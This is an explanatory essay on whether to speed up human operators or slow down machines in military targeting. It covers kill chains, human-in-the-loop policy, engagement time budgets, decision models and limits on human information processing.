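# Faster human operators or slower machines: preserving deliberation in combat

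## What does it mean to speed up people or slow down machines in combat?

Armed forces use software to find targets, rank them, match weapons to them and, in some systems, fire. The software works too fast for a person to follow step by step, but governments maintain that a person should still judge how their forces use violence. When the computer needs seconds and the person needs minutes, one response is to make the person faster, with drugs, brain stimulation, implants or an AI assistant. Another is to slow the machine, or the procedure around it, so that a person can stop and judge.

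People who favour either course usually want to preserve deliberation, which means weighing the reasons for and against an attack with enough time and information to reach a different decision. They fear ratification, where a person approves a machine's proposal without any examination that could have changed the outcome.

### One air strike, step by step

At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the American invasion of Iraq, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber to the site, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater there, according to *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017). Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December.

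The strike followed what soldiers call the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The American version goes back to a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The six steps below come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual that was published after the Baghdad strike but fits it well enough.

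1. **Find.** A sensor or an observer detects something that may be a target.
2. **Fix.** Analysts confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and estimate how long it will stay open to attack.
3. **Track.** Sensors stay on it, and staff update that estimate.
4. **Target.** Staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians and compare ways of attacking. Someone with the authority to do so then approves the attack or refuses it.
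5. **Engage.** The order goes to the crew, who must receive and understand it. Identification continues, in case something changes.
6. **Assess.** Observers confirm the impact and make a first estimate of the damage.

People make the formal decision in the fourth step and have a last chance to call off the attack in the fifth. But they exercise judgment at other points too. In Baghdad, somebody had to accept at the "fix" step that the man in the report was Hussein, and every later step depended on that judgment. Long before any sighting, commanders set priorities and staff list places that nobody may strike. For urgent targets, the Department advises making as many decisions as possible in advance.

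The time budget is the time between detecting a target and the last moment at which a decision can still matter. In Baghdad it was an hour at most, which had to cover identification, legal checks, the choice of weapon and the decision itself. Commanders could speed up this process well before modern AI. Staff can run the checks in parallel, and an aircraft that carries both sensors and bombs can sometimes go from detection to attack with, in the manual's words, a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The decision itself is harder to speed up when an attack may kill civilians. The Department's rule is that the decision to authorise such an attack may not rest on numbers and mechanical procedure alone, so somebody still has to judge whether the attack is worth it, even if software produces the casualty estimate instantly.

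### Loops, and where a person stands in them

The theory behind the wish for speed comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and colonel, who described combat decisions as a repeating OODA loop: observe, orient (make sense of what one has seen), decide and act. Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) records that Boyd used the term for years before defining it on paper in his last briefing, in January 1996. Until then, he nearly always wrote of operating "inside" an opponent's loop. This means acting again before the opponent has adjusted to the last move, so that his decisions keep responding to a situation that has already changed. Some analysts predict that if both sides pursue this with computers, they will reach a battlefield singularity, the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions to keep up.

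Boyd's own diagram of the four-step loop includes an arrow that runs straight from orienting to acting and skips the explicit decision. Practised pilots are fast partly because they do not deliberate about each move. Evidence that people go round the loop faster is therefore not yet evidence that they deliberate faster.

Writers on autonomous weapons use "loop" differently, to describe a person's position relative to the machine. A person *in* the loop must approve an attack before it happens. Human Rights Watch (2013) put armed drones of that time in this class. A person *on* the loop watches while the machine proceeds, and can stop it. American policy calls such weapons "operator-supervised" and requires that their operators be able to break off an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable (Enemark, *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*). A person *before*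 the loop sets the terms in advance (where the system may operate, for how long, against what kinds of object) and takes no part in the individual attack.

If the person in the loop does not answer in time, no attack takes place, whereas an attack supervised by a person on the loop goes ahead. Not attacking is safe for a civilian but may be fatal for a ship with a missile coming at it. The person before the loop has ample time to decide, but the facts may change before the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then returns to civilian use before the strike. For this reason, the ICRC would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

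These labels are cruder than they look. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, cites the flight manual for the US Navy's F/A-18 jet, under which pilots stay "out of the loop" during a catapult launch but monitor it closely, so in the terms above they are on the loop. They keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer does this job better and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn concludes that adding a human does not by itself make a machine safe, and can make matters worse when the human is already under strain.

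Law and policy also depend on the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United Nations describes autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Governments have argued over the details for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2026 the chair of the treaty's expert group told delegates that a system's capability is what counts, whatever its designers intended. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he also said that soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves, while soldiers who give the weapon a class of objects and let it select among them are using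 an autonomous weapon.

A decision-support system sorts information or recommends targets and actions, and leaves formal approval to a person. Because it doesn't fire anything itself, it can fall outside the rules for weapons. Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which on its face covers a program that only produces a list of targets. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so the boundary between decision support and weapons is unlikely to settle soon. That boundary matters less for deliberation than for law. An officer who approves every name on a list without looking into any of them has decided very little, even though they are in the loop and use no autonomous weapon.

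### Meaningful human control, or appropriate human judgment

Many critics of autonomous weapons answer this worry by asking for meaningful human control, the requirement that a person's part in the use of force be informed, timely and able to change the outcome. The ICRC uses the phrase in its call for binding rules, and so does the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, but they stress different parts of it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) names users' working understanding of the system as a key component. The ICRC emphasises testing in realistic conditions and predictable behaviour, since nobody controls a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee. Enemark, a scholar of international relations, adds that people must have time to override the machine before its error does harm, which may include time to check whether it has labelled a target correctly or whether its damage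 estimate is sound.

The United States instead requires designers, under Directive 3000.09, to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon adopted this wording in 2012 and kept it in 2023. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, describes it as a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. British policy similarly calls for "context-appropriate human involvement".

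There is a reasonable case for "appropriate". Kahn argues that it covers the whole range of systems, including those where direct control would do harm, and that it leaves people responsible for what the systems do. Enemark, who favours the other phrase, grants that the word at least implies that some kinds of human involvement are not enough. But the word specifies little. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying over the ambiguities of 2012. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to be more specific in a draft defence bill, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. Weapons would have to permit supervision, include a means of intervening or shutting them down, give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. These requirements would help an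 operator who had time to use them, but none of them sets a minimum time.

Diplomats have tried to combine the two formulas. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the report that the group adopted by consensus in September 2026 also requires both. States still disagree considerably about what these words mean. In the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting that month for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose its forms and methods, while Austria insists that humans must always remain in control. An earlier UN transcript records Türkiye's statement that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. JURIST reports that the conference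 failed in November to agree on negotiating a binding treaty, which the United States and Russia were among those opposing, and gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument whose legal force states will decide later.

### Three responses to a speed gap

Enemark illustrates the options with "loyal wingmen", armed drones that fly alongside a fighter jet under its pilot's supervision. The US Air Force has envisaged up to five per jet. The pilot gives general instructions and steps in when necessary. With enough drones and fast enough fighting, even a well-trained pilot with a good display will be unable to follow what the drones are doing.

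The air force could then hand the decision to the machine. Enemark thinks this will sometimes be too risky militarily as well as ethically unacceptable, and he notes that no government publicly advocates complete delegation. The air force could instead limit the machine, for instance by capping how fast the software processes data. He objects that an air force that slows its own software may lose to one that does not. Limits can also be set outside the software. For example, a procedure can include a pause point, a fixed place where action stops until a person has made a required check or judgment.

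The remaining option is to enhance the person. Air forces have given pilots stimulants since the Second World War. More ambitious proposals involve stimulating the brain or fitting a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both, without using the muscles or senses. Enemark rejects such interfaces, partly because he doubts that a pilot so closely joined to the software would still judge it independently.

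AI assistance also speeds people up, without altering the brain. An officer whose software has already searched the video, compared the maps and drafted three options will reach a decision sooner than one who must do all that by hand. Kahn describes the hope that software will handle the technical detail, leaving people more time to deliberate about larger choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law. But commanders may use the saved time to approve more targets. Relying on the assistant also invites automation bias, in which people trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants and so follow wrong advice or miss what the machine failed to flag. People therefore need to check the assistant's output, which takes some of the time it saved.

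### A working test of deliberation

None of the official formulas makes it possible to look at a particular approval and tell whether the person deliberated. A rough test can. The person must have:

1. had the relevant facts;
2. had time to weigh them;
3. been able to reach a different answer, which would have taken effect.

All three conditions are necessary, but they are not quite sufficient, because someone with the facts, the time and the authority can still approve a proposal without thinking it through, which is also ratification. The test has no fixed minimum time, since hard questions take longer than simple ones, and it doesn't require the right answer. The commanders in Baghdad had most of an hour, which may have been enough to meet the second condition. That doesn't mean they had the relevant facts, and they could have met every condition and still bombed the wrong place.

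A human can formally approve an attack without having the time or information to judge it. Enemark imagines a pilot whose drones supply a list of targets on which the software has wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat. In a version with invented numbers, the list has eight aircraft, the pilot has twelve seconds to respond, and his screen shows the tag "hostile" without the evidence for it. He presses "approve". He was in the loop and had the authority to refuse, and a refusal would have stopped the missiles, so the third condition is met. The other two are not, because he had a second and a half for each aircraft while flying his own, and he didn't know that one of them was civilian. Another minute would not be enough, because he would still see only the same eight tags.

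## Will fighting become too fast for human decisions?

The pilot with twelve seconds for eight aircraft is imaginary, but military writers have predicted for 25 years that real operators will end up in his position. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal, Adams (2001) expected weapons to become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. At the time, armed drones were a novelty and machine learning had little military use.

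The phrase "battlefield singularity" comes from China. In March 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, published an article on China Military Online about how AI would change the rules of war. According to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Chen expected that once combat outpaced the human mind, commanders would supervise "on the loop" while machines did most of the fighting. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) quotes what seems to be the same article and attributes it to China's defence ministry. That attribution gives the article too much weight, because it was one author's forecast and Kania found no formal Chinese military strategy for AI at the time.

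A year later John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, revived the word "hyperwar" for a similar idea. They meant a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, according to American Security Project's *Hyperwar*. In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from a later book, Husain and Allen argue that people can make only so many decisions before they tire and fall back on instinct. Software does not tire, and an army can copy it cheaply, so it can make an almost unlimited number of decisions. People do get tired, but the evidence Husain and Allen cite is weaker than they make it sound. They cite the finding that judges decide appeals badly when short of glucose, which goes back to a study of Israeli parole boards. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in 2011 that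 the order of the cases was not random, since prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a meal break.

In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain predicted that machines would shrink the loop "to nothingness". But he warned that giving up human control too soon would endanger safety, and he left people to decide whether to start a war.

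Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, would have delegated less. The Daily Herald quoted him as saying, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." He made an exception for things that go faster than human reaction time, such as cyber and electronic warfare. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*, his larger aim was to enhance and speed up human control of forces without replacing it.

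### The argument as a set of premises

These writers differ on how far to go, but a common argument runs through their texts:

1. The side that decides and acts faster wins.
2. Machines decide and act much faster than people.
3. Rivals will use that speed, whatever restraint others show.
4. So an armed force must take its people out of the loop or enhance them, or else lose.

The conclusion leaves out some options, such as detecting the threat earlier or making the decision in advance. *Meaningful human command* (2023) starts from similar premises and proposes that commanders write directives beforehand. The concern is that people who cannot keep up with a machine stop understanding what it does, and so can no longer bear moral and legal responsibility for it.

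### Does the faster side win?

Popular accounts of John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) suggest that the faster side has the advantage. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *OODA*, the American military believed in the late 1990s that better shared information would let it go through the loop faster than an enemy and so paralyse him.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, objects that Boyd's loop is about more than speed. Boyd put orientation at its centre. Experience, culture and the analysis of new information shape what a person notices, and therefore every later step. An air force that misunderstands a situation can go through the loop quickly and still strike the wrong building. The Baghdad strike of 2003 was quick, but Hussein survived it. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes a related point from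 Marine Corps doctrine, that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation".

Johnson argues that AI makes human judgment more important. He writes that automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgment required is fairly predictable. Often neither is true in war, because the enemy reacts and the situation is new. Closely connected systems also react quickly and leave little time to recover from a fault, so an armed force that relies on them will need commanders who can improvise when the unexpected happens. This is a good argument that human judgment is needed, but it doesn't give commanders time to exercise that judgment, and they may need it most when they have the least time.

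He also doubts that AI can reliably help people understand a strategic situation, but he based that doubt on the software of 2022. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can now carry out every step from observing to acting, and that it does some narrow tasks better than the people it assists.

Defenders of the speed argument can accept most of what Johnson says about orientation and still cite missile defence as a case for automation. A missile skimming the waves towards a warship at nearly the speed of sound needs very little interpretation. The crew has good information, a routine judgment to make and only seconds to make it, which is close to the conditions under which Johnson himself favours automation. The two sides are therefore partly talking about different engagements. According to the National Academies record of a US Air Force workshop, one speaker observed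 that speed may mean different things at different levels of command.

The total time is what matters in any of these engagements, and the decision takes up only part of it. Work told Joint Force Quarterly (2017) that the point was to achieve effects on the battlefield faster, as well as to decide faster. Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes: 43 for staff work, 5 for the commander's decision and 12 for the aircraft to arrive. Removing the commander would save a twelfth of the time. If software cuts the staff work to one minute, the strike takes 18 minutes and the commander accounts for more than a quarter of it, so he looks like the obstacle even though he is no slower than before. The Cipher Brief's contributor likewise says that software can cut the time for observing and orienting almost to nothing, which leaves the person who decides as the limit. In this example, though, the aircraft would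 still take 12 minutes to arrive, and targeting software cannot shorten that.

### Are machines faster, and will rivals let them loose?

Machines are faster than people at narrow tasks. Software has beaten a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight, as American Security Project recounts. The gap is now very wide in cyber defence. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker cited by The Cipher Brief, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, so a repair that waits overnight for human approval may come too late.

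An article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, argues that putting a person in a machine-speed kill chain makes the chain work worse, however good the person's judgment, because it demands complex decisions at a rate that doesn't suit people. This is plausible where each decision must be made within seconds. But the claim depends on how performance is measured. If the measure is targets struck per hour, a person who stops a mistaken strike also makes the chain work worse. Speed also multiplies errors, as the title of CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) suggests.

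The evidence about rivals is thinner. Robert Work suspected that authoritarian governments would like weapons that act independently, because such weapons concentrate control in a few leaders. Elsa Kania thought that China's armed forces might be more willing than America's to take people out of the loop, and noted how little the Chinese forces had discussed the legal and ethical limits. She also thought they probably cared about keeping their systems controllable. Chinese researchers had already adopted the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop and used it in a patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones.

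Chinese military writers formed these ideas partly by studying American programmes, and American writers now cite the Chinese articles as a sign of what is coming. Each side can treat the other's speculation as a reason to hurry. Assuming that rivals will hold back would be unwise, but these texts are better evidence of what people feared than of what any government had decided.

Forecasts of this kind have also been wrong before. Herr (2015) recalls in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030* that analysts in the 1960s expected human performance to matter much less in future combat. The United States built its F-4 Phantom fighter without a gun because its planners thought missiles had ended the close dogfight. After hard experience over Vietnam, the Air Force put a gun in later models and the Navy founded its Topgun school to teach pilots to dogfight again. AI may well change combat more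 than those missiles did, but it is still sensible to examine how much time particular engagements allow.

### How much time is there?

A warship's radar cannot detect a missile hidden by the curve of the Earth. If the antenna stands *a* metres above the water and the missile flies at *m* metres, the radar can first detect it at roughly 4.12 × (√*a* + √*m*) kilometres. With the antenna at 16 metres and the missile at 4, that is about 25 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 83 seconds, and one travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers it in 25.

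The time to decide is shorter than either figure, because the ship must launch its own interceptor early enough. Suppose the interceptor has to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship and averages 900 metres per second, so it needs about 6 seconds to get there. The slower missile reaches that point 67 seconds after detection, so the ship must launch within 61 seconds of detection. For the faster missile, the limit is 14 seconds. If the radar and crew take 10 seconds to establish that the object is real and hostile, the officer in charge has 51 seconds to decide on the slower missile and about 4 on the faster one. If four missiles come at once, he has about 13 seconds for each if they are the slower type and about one second for each if they are the faster type.

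An officer with 51 seconds has time to weigh a decision, but with 4 seconds he can do little more than press a button. Making him a fifth faster would cut a five-second decision to four, which is just fast enough for one missile but too slow for four missiles. Raising the radar helps far more. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres can detect the same missile at about 234 km, which leaves nearly four minutes even if the missile travels at 1,000 metres per second.

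Other engagements allow very different amounts of time. The figures below are upper limits, because identification and the flight of the defender's or attacker's weapon take up some of that time. The Baghdad figure is historical, and the others are calculated from assumed speeds and distances, except for the fixed target, where no such calculation applies.

| Engagement | Example | Longest possible time budget |
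|---|---|---|
| Close-in missile defence | A missile 2 km from the ship | 7 seconds at 300 m/s; 2 seconds at 1,000 m/s |
| Missile defence from the radar horizon | A missile 25 km from the ship | 83 seconds at 300 m/s; 25 seconds at 1,000 m/s |
| Drone defence | A small drone seen at 600 m, flying at 30 m/s | 20 seconds |
| Drone defence | A larger drone seen at 5 km, flying at 50 m/s | 100 seconds |
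| Air combat | Two jets 60 km apart, each flying at the other at 300 m/s | 100 seconds |
| Moving target | A lorry 10 km from cover, driving at 60 km/h | 10 minutes |
| Moving target | The Baghdad strike of 2003 | An hour at most |
| Nuclear warning | A missile that covers 10,000 km at an average of 6 km/s | 28 minutes |
| Pre-planned target | A bridge or bunker | Days or longer, because the attacker picks the time |

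### Where the claim holds

Navies accepted long before modern AI that close-in missile defence can be too fast for human decisions. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, has an autonomous mode in which it selects a target, analyses the threat and fires by itself, according to the American Security Project. Aegis, the air-defence system of American destroyers, can wait for an operator's order or automatically engage anything that meets criteria the crew set beforehand, while an operator keeps the power to stop it. Engineers programme anti-missile systems to fire on their own because the human brain cannot react fast enough, according to The Economist's *War at hyperspeed*. These systems mostly destroy missiles, so their autonomy is easier to reconcile with Work's refusal to give machines lethal authority.

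Human judgment still has a place here, but it comes earlier, when somebody decides whether a given ship in a given stretch of sea should switch on the automatic mode. A captain under attack in the open ocean and a captain next to a busy air corridor can reasonably reach different answers, and they may have hours to decide. Once the mode is on and a missile is 2 km away, the operator's power to stop the gun is of very little use. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point calls this an "authority gap" between what a commander may decide and what the machine does in the seconds before anyone can intervene.

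Designers can narrow that gap by setting different rules for different objects. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes a defence that fires at incoming rockets immediately but may need a human decision when it detects something as large as an aircraft. A ship's radar can see an airliner at cruising height from hundreds of kilometres away, so there is usually time for a human to decide.

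Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with an exemption for time-critical defences. The exemption makes sense, since five seconds would take up all the time the officer has against the faster missile. In other attacks, five seconds might be enough for a person to catch a glaring mistake, but not to find out who is inside a building.

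Much routine work in cyber defence does move too fast for human decisions. Delay is harmful, and the defender can often undo a bad repair. The Cipher Brief's contributor therefore wants separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions, and regards killing as a much harder case than patching software.

For drones and air combat, the answer depends largely on how many aircraft a person must judge at once. One officer can judge a single drone in 100 seconds, but not fifty. The war in Ukraine shows that people can still run fairly complicated robotic attacks. In one assault by unmanned systems, pilots in separate places watched the same video feeds and timed their moves by hand, and infantry then took the position. Drones there increasingly fall back on onboard programming, in large part because jamming cuts their radio link to the operator, a problem that faster operators would not solve.

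The claim that fighting will become too fast for human decisions is most dangerous in nuclear warning, which leaves only minutes to decide. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of an American attack was a false alarm. He relied on a guess and gut instinct under enormous stress, as Kania (2018) recounts in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*. He did not have all the facts, so this was hardly careful deliberation. But he had time to doubt the machine, and an automatic response would have removed that chance. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, imagines a Pacific crisis in which leaders receive recommendations with confidence scores within minutes, before they know for certain who did what. She expects the advantage to go to those who can "decide faster without losing control".

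The claim is weakest for targets on land, especially fixed ones. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note that the United States used AI decision-support systems in its war against Iran, but finding a bridge in a second with software doesn't mean an officer has to decide any faster whether to strike it. If a headquarters wants one officer to approve 200 such targets in a ten-hour day, he has three minutes for each and may feel as rushed as the officer on the ship. However, the headquarters set his deadline and could change it, while the officer on the ship has to decide before the enemy's missile arrives.

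## How much faster can a person be made to decide?

A healthy adult takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. There is almost nothing to judge, so nearly all of that time goes to perceiving the light and pressing the button. A decision about an attack has a third stage, judging, between perceiving and acting. The brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image, according to *Artificial Stupidity*, and a finger already on the button takes about as long to press it. Judging can take a few tenths of a second if the question is which of two lights came on, or days if the question is whether destroying a bridge justifies the civilian deaths it will probably cause.

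A brain-computer interface mostly shortens the time a person takes to perceive and act. Suppose the officer on the ship needs 0.3 seconds to take in a warning and 0.3 seconds to press the button. A perfect device that removed both delays would give him 0.6 seconds more to judge. That is a useful 15% of his time if he has 4 seconds in all, as he did with the faster missile, and about 1% if he has 51. Operators lose more time than this on real consoles, where they have to search several screens and click through menus, but a better console can recover much of it without a brain-computer interface.

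### The drift-diffusion model

For the judging stage, psychologists have a precise model of quick choices between two answers, the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. An operator might have to say, for example, whether a blip on a radar screen is a missile or a bird. The evidence arrives moment by moment and is noisy, so the blip may look fast, then slow, then fast again. In the model, the operator keeps a running total that rises when the evidence favours "missile" and falls when it favours "bird". He answers "missile" when the total reaches an upper threshold and "bird" when it reaches a lower one. He makes a mistake if noise carries the total to the wrong threshold.

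Two numbers determine how fast and how accurate he is. The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer, so it is high when the evidence is clear. The threshold, *a*, is the distance the total must cover before he commits himself, so it is high when he is cautious. Researchers usually fix the noise at 1, as *Semantic influences on object detection* explains, which turns the drift into a ratio of signal to noise. If the total starts at zero and the thresholds lie at +*a* and −*a*, the formulas in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* reduce to these:

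accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

mean judging time = (*a* / *v*) × tanh(*av*)

Here exp(*x*) is 2.718 raised to the power *x*, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Perceiving and acting take time in addition to judging. The table gives judging times in seconds for convenience, but only the comparison between them matters.

| Case | Accuracy | Mean judging time |
|---|---|---|
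| Starting case (*a* = 1, *v* = 1) | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hurrying (*a* = 0.5, *v* = 1) | 73% | 0.23 |
| Waiting longer (*a* = 2, *v* = 1) | 98% | 1.93 |
| Better evidence (*a* = 1, *v* = 2) | 98% | 0.48 |
| Better evidence and hurrying (*a* = 0.5, *v* = 2) | 88% | 0.19 |
| Head start towards the wrong answer (*a* = 1, *v* = 1) | 64% | 0.79 |
| The same head start and hurrying (*a* = 0.5, *v* = 1) | 46% | 0.21 |
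| Head start towards the right answer (*a* = 1, *v* = 1) | 97% | 0.44 |

An operator who hurries lowers his threshold. Halving it cuts his judging time by more than two thirds but raises his mistakes from 12 in 100 to 27. Better evidence, from a sharper sensor or from training in what to look for, makes him faster and raises his accuracy from 88% to 98%. He could reach 98% with the original evidence by waiting, but that would take four times as long as with the better evidence. If he hurries with the better evidence, he matches his original 88% in a quarter of the original time.

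A faster interface changes neither *a* nor *v*. If it cuts the time spent perceiving and acting by 0.2 seconds, the operator answers 0.2 seconds sooner and is still right 88% of the time.

More time doesn't always help either. For the imaginary pilot with only eight "hostile" tags to go on, the drift is zero, so the model gives 50% accuracy however high the threshold. In *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, the best policy for someone who wants as many right answers as possible in a fixed time is to answer quickly if the evidence is very clear or worthless, and to wait if it is in between. That suits a laboratory, where a wrong answer does little harm, but a pilot with worthless evidence would do better to refuse.

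The model can represent a machine's recommendation as a head start toward one threshold. Suppose software has labelled the bird a missile and the operator half believes it, so his total starts halfway to the wrong threshold. His accuracy falls to 64%. If he also hurries, it falls to 46%, which is worse than chance.

When the machine is right, though, the same head start raises his accuracy to 97% and saves time. With a machine that is right nine times in ten, an unhurried operator averages 94% accuracy in 0.47 seconds, which is better and faster than he would be alone. But more than half of his remaining mistakes occur when the machine is wrong, and those are the errors he is there to catch. Experiments with real advice find a similar pull, though its strength varies.

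The model has limits even in the laboratory. Its basic form predicts that mistakes take as long on average as right answers, which isn't true of people. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference* calls this version incompatible with data from humans or rats. Researchers correct the model by letting the drift or the starting point vary from one trial to the next. They have also extended it to choices among three options and between things of different value, according to *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*.

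Judging proportionality is a different kind of task. A commander must decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. He must work out which facts matter, and he can reject both answers and ask for a smaller bomb or wait until the street is empty. Nobody can tell from the table how often he would get this right. Hurrying probably reduces accuracy here too, but the model can't show by how much.

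### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements from most of a century and estimated that a person can take in and act on about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The measure counts only differences that change the result, so hitting a key harder adds nothing because the text stays the same.

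Slow perception and thought limit people more than slow fingers do. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has some 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or 65 bits of information, so he perceived and memorised it at just under 12 bits per second. A device that let him turn the cube by thought would not have shortened that stage.

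Ten bits per second is a round figure for a fairly wide range. Zheng and Meister list about 5 bits per second for choosing between buttons in a laboratory, 18 for memorising a pack of cards, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Some of the spread comes from different ways of counting, because estimates that account for more of a language's predictability are lower. Even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with the billion or so that the senses gather.

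The figure has drawn objections. Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei finds the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but thinks unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that even a crude description of a moving body's posture takes about 465 bits per second.

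Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how both figures can be right. A practised cube-solver makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn next. The rest of the process is far more complicated, but it relies on trained movements, touch and the mechanics of the cube rather than fresh choices. A drone pilot's hand on a stick may therefore carry much more than 10 bits per second, but choosing whether to attack what the drone has found is still slow.

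People can still approve targets quickly despite the limit. Choosing "approve" or "refuse" conveys at most one bit, so an officer could in principle press a button several times a second, but he couldn't examine anything at that rate. Adults read English at roughly 240 words a minute, so a 200-word summary of the evidence takes 50 seconds, nearly all the time the officer on the ship had for the slower missile. Because deliberation requires much more information than ratification, a tighter deadline cuts into deliberation first.

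Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, regards slow speech and typing as a "bandwidth problem" that an implant could solve, according to Scientific American. But Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* reports that Zheng and Meister's work implies people would communicate through such an implant at the same 10 bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts that perception and behaviour are limited to less than 50 bits per second. He heads Paradromics, which also makes brain implants, so he has a commercial reason to prefer a higher figure.

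Jiang is more cautious, because every existing measurement comes from people using their natural bodies. People may form plans faster than they can type or speak them, though nobody has yet measured this. He expects better interfaces to bring real gains at first, by reducing errors and shortening the path from intention to action, and then much smaller gains as the speed at which people form intentions becomes the limit.

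### Brain stimulation

If the brain limits how fast a person can decide, one option is to stimulate it. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current, usually 1 or 2 milliamps, through the head from electrodes on the skin. The current makes brain cells slightly more or less likely to fire, but does not trigger them directly. The US Air Force has studied tDCS for years as a way to keep operators alert and help them do several things at once.

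*The Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) on Multitasking Throughput Capacity* (Nelson, McKinley and colleagues, 2016) reports a well-known trial in which 20 people from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base were randomly divided into two groups of ten. One group received 2 milliamps over the left front of the brain for 30 minutes. The other received a sham treatment, with the current on for only 30 seconds so that it felt the same. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was in which group. Participants received the treatment while working for 36 minutes on four tasks at once: resetting lights and dials, tuning a radio, managing fluid levels in tanks and holding a drifting cursor inside a circle. The tasks came faster every four minutes.

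The stimulated group levelled off at about 1.3 bits per second and the sham group at about 1.0, on a scale specific to this test. A gain of about a quarter would be valuable if real. But the groups already differed in the first four minutes, at the lightest load, when the stimulated group dealt with 89% of the input and the sham group with 76%. The current may have worked at once, as Nelson and colleagues suggest, or the stimulated group may have contained better multitaskers. Everyone had done the same tasks without stimulation the day before, so comparing the two groups' scores from that day could have helped show which explanation was right, but the article does not report this comparison.

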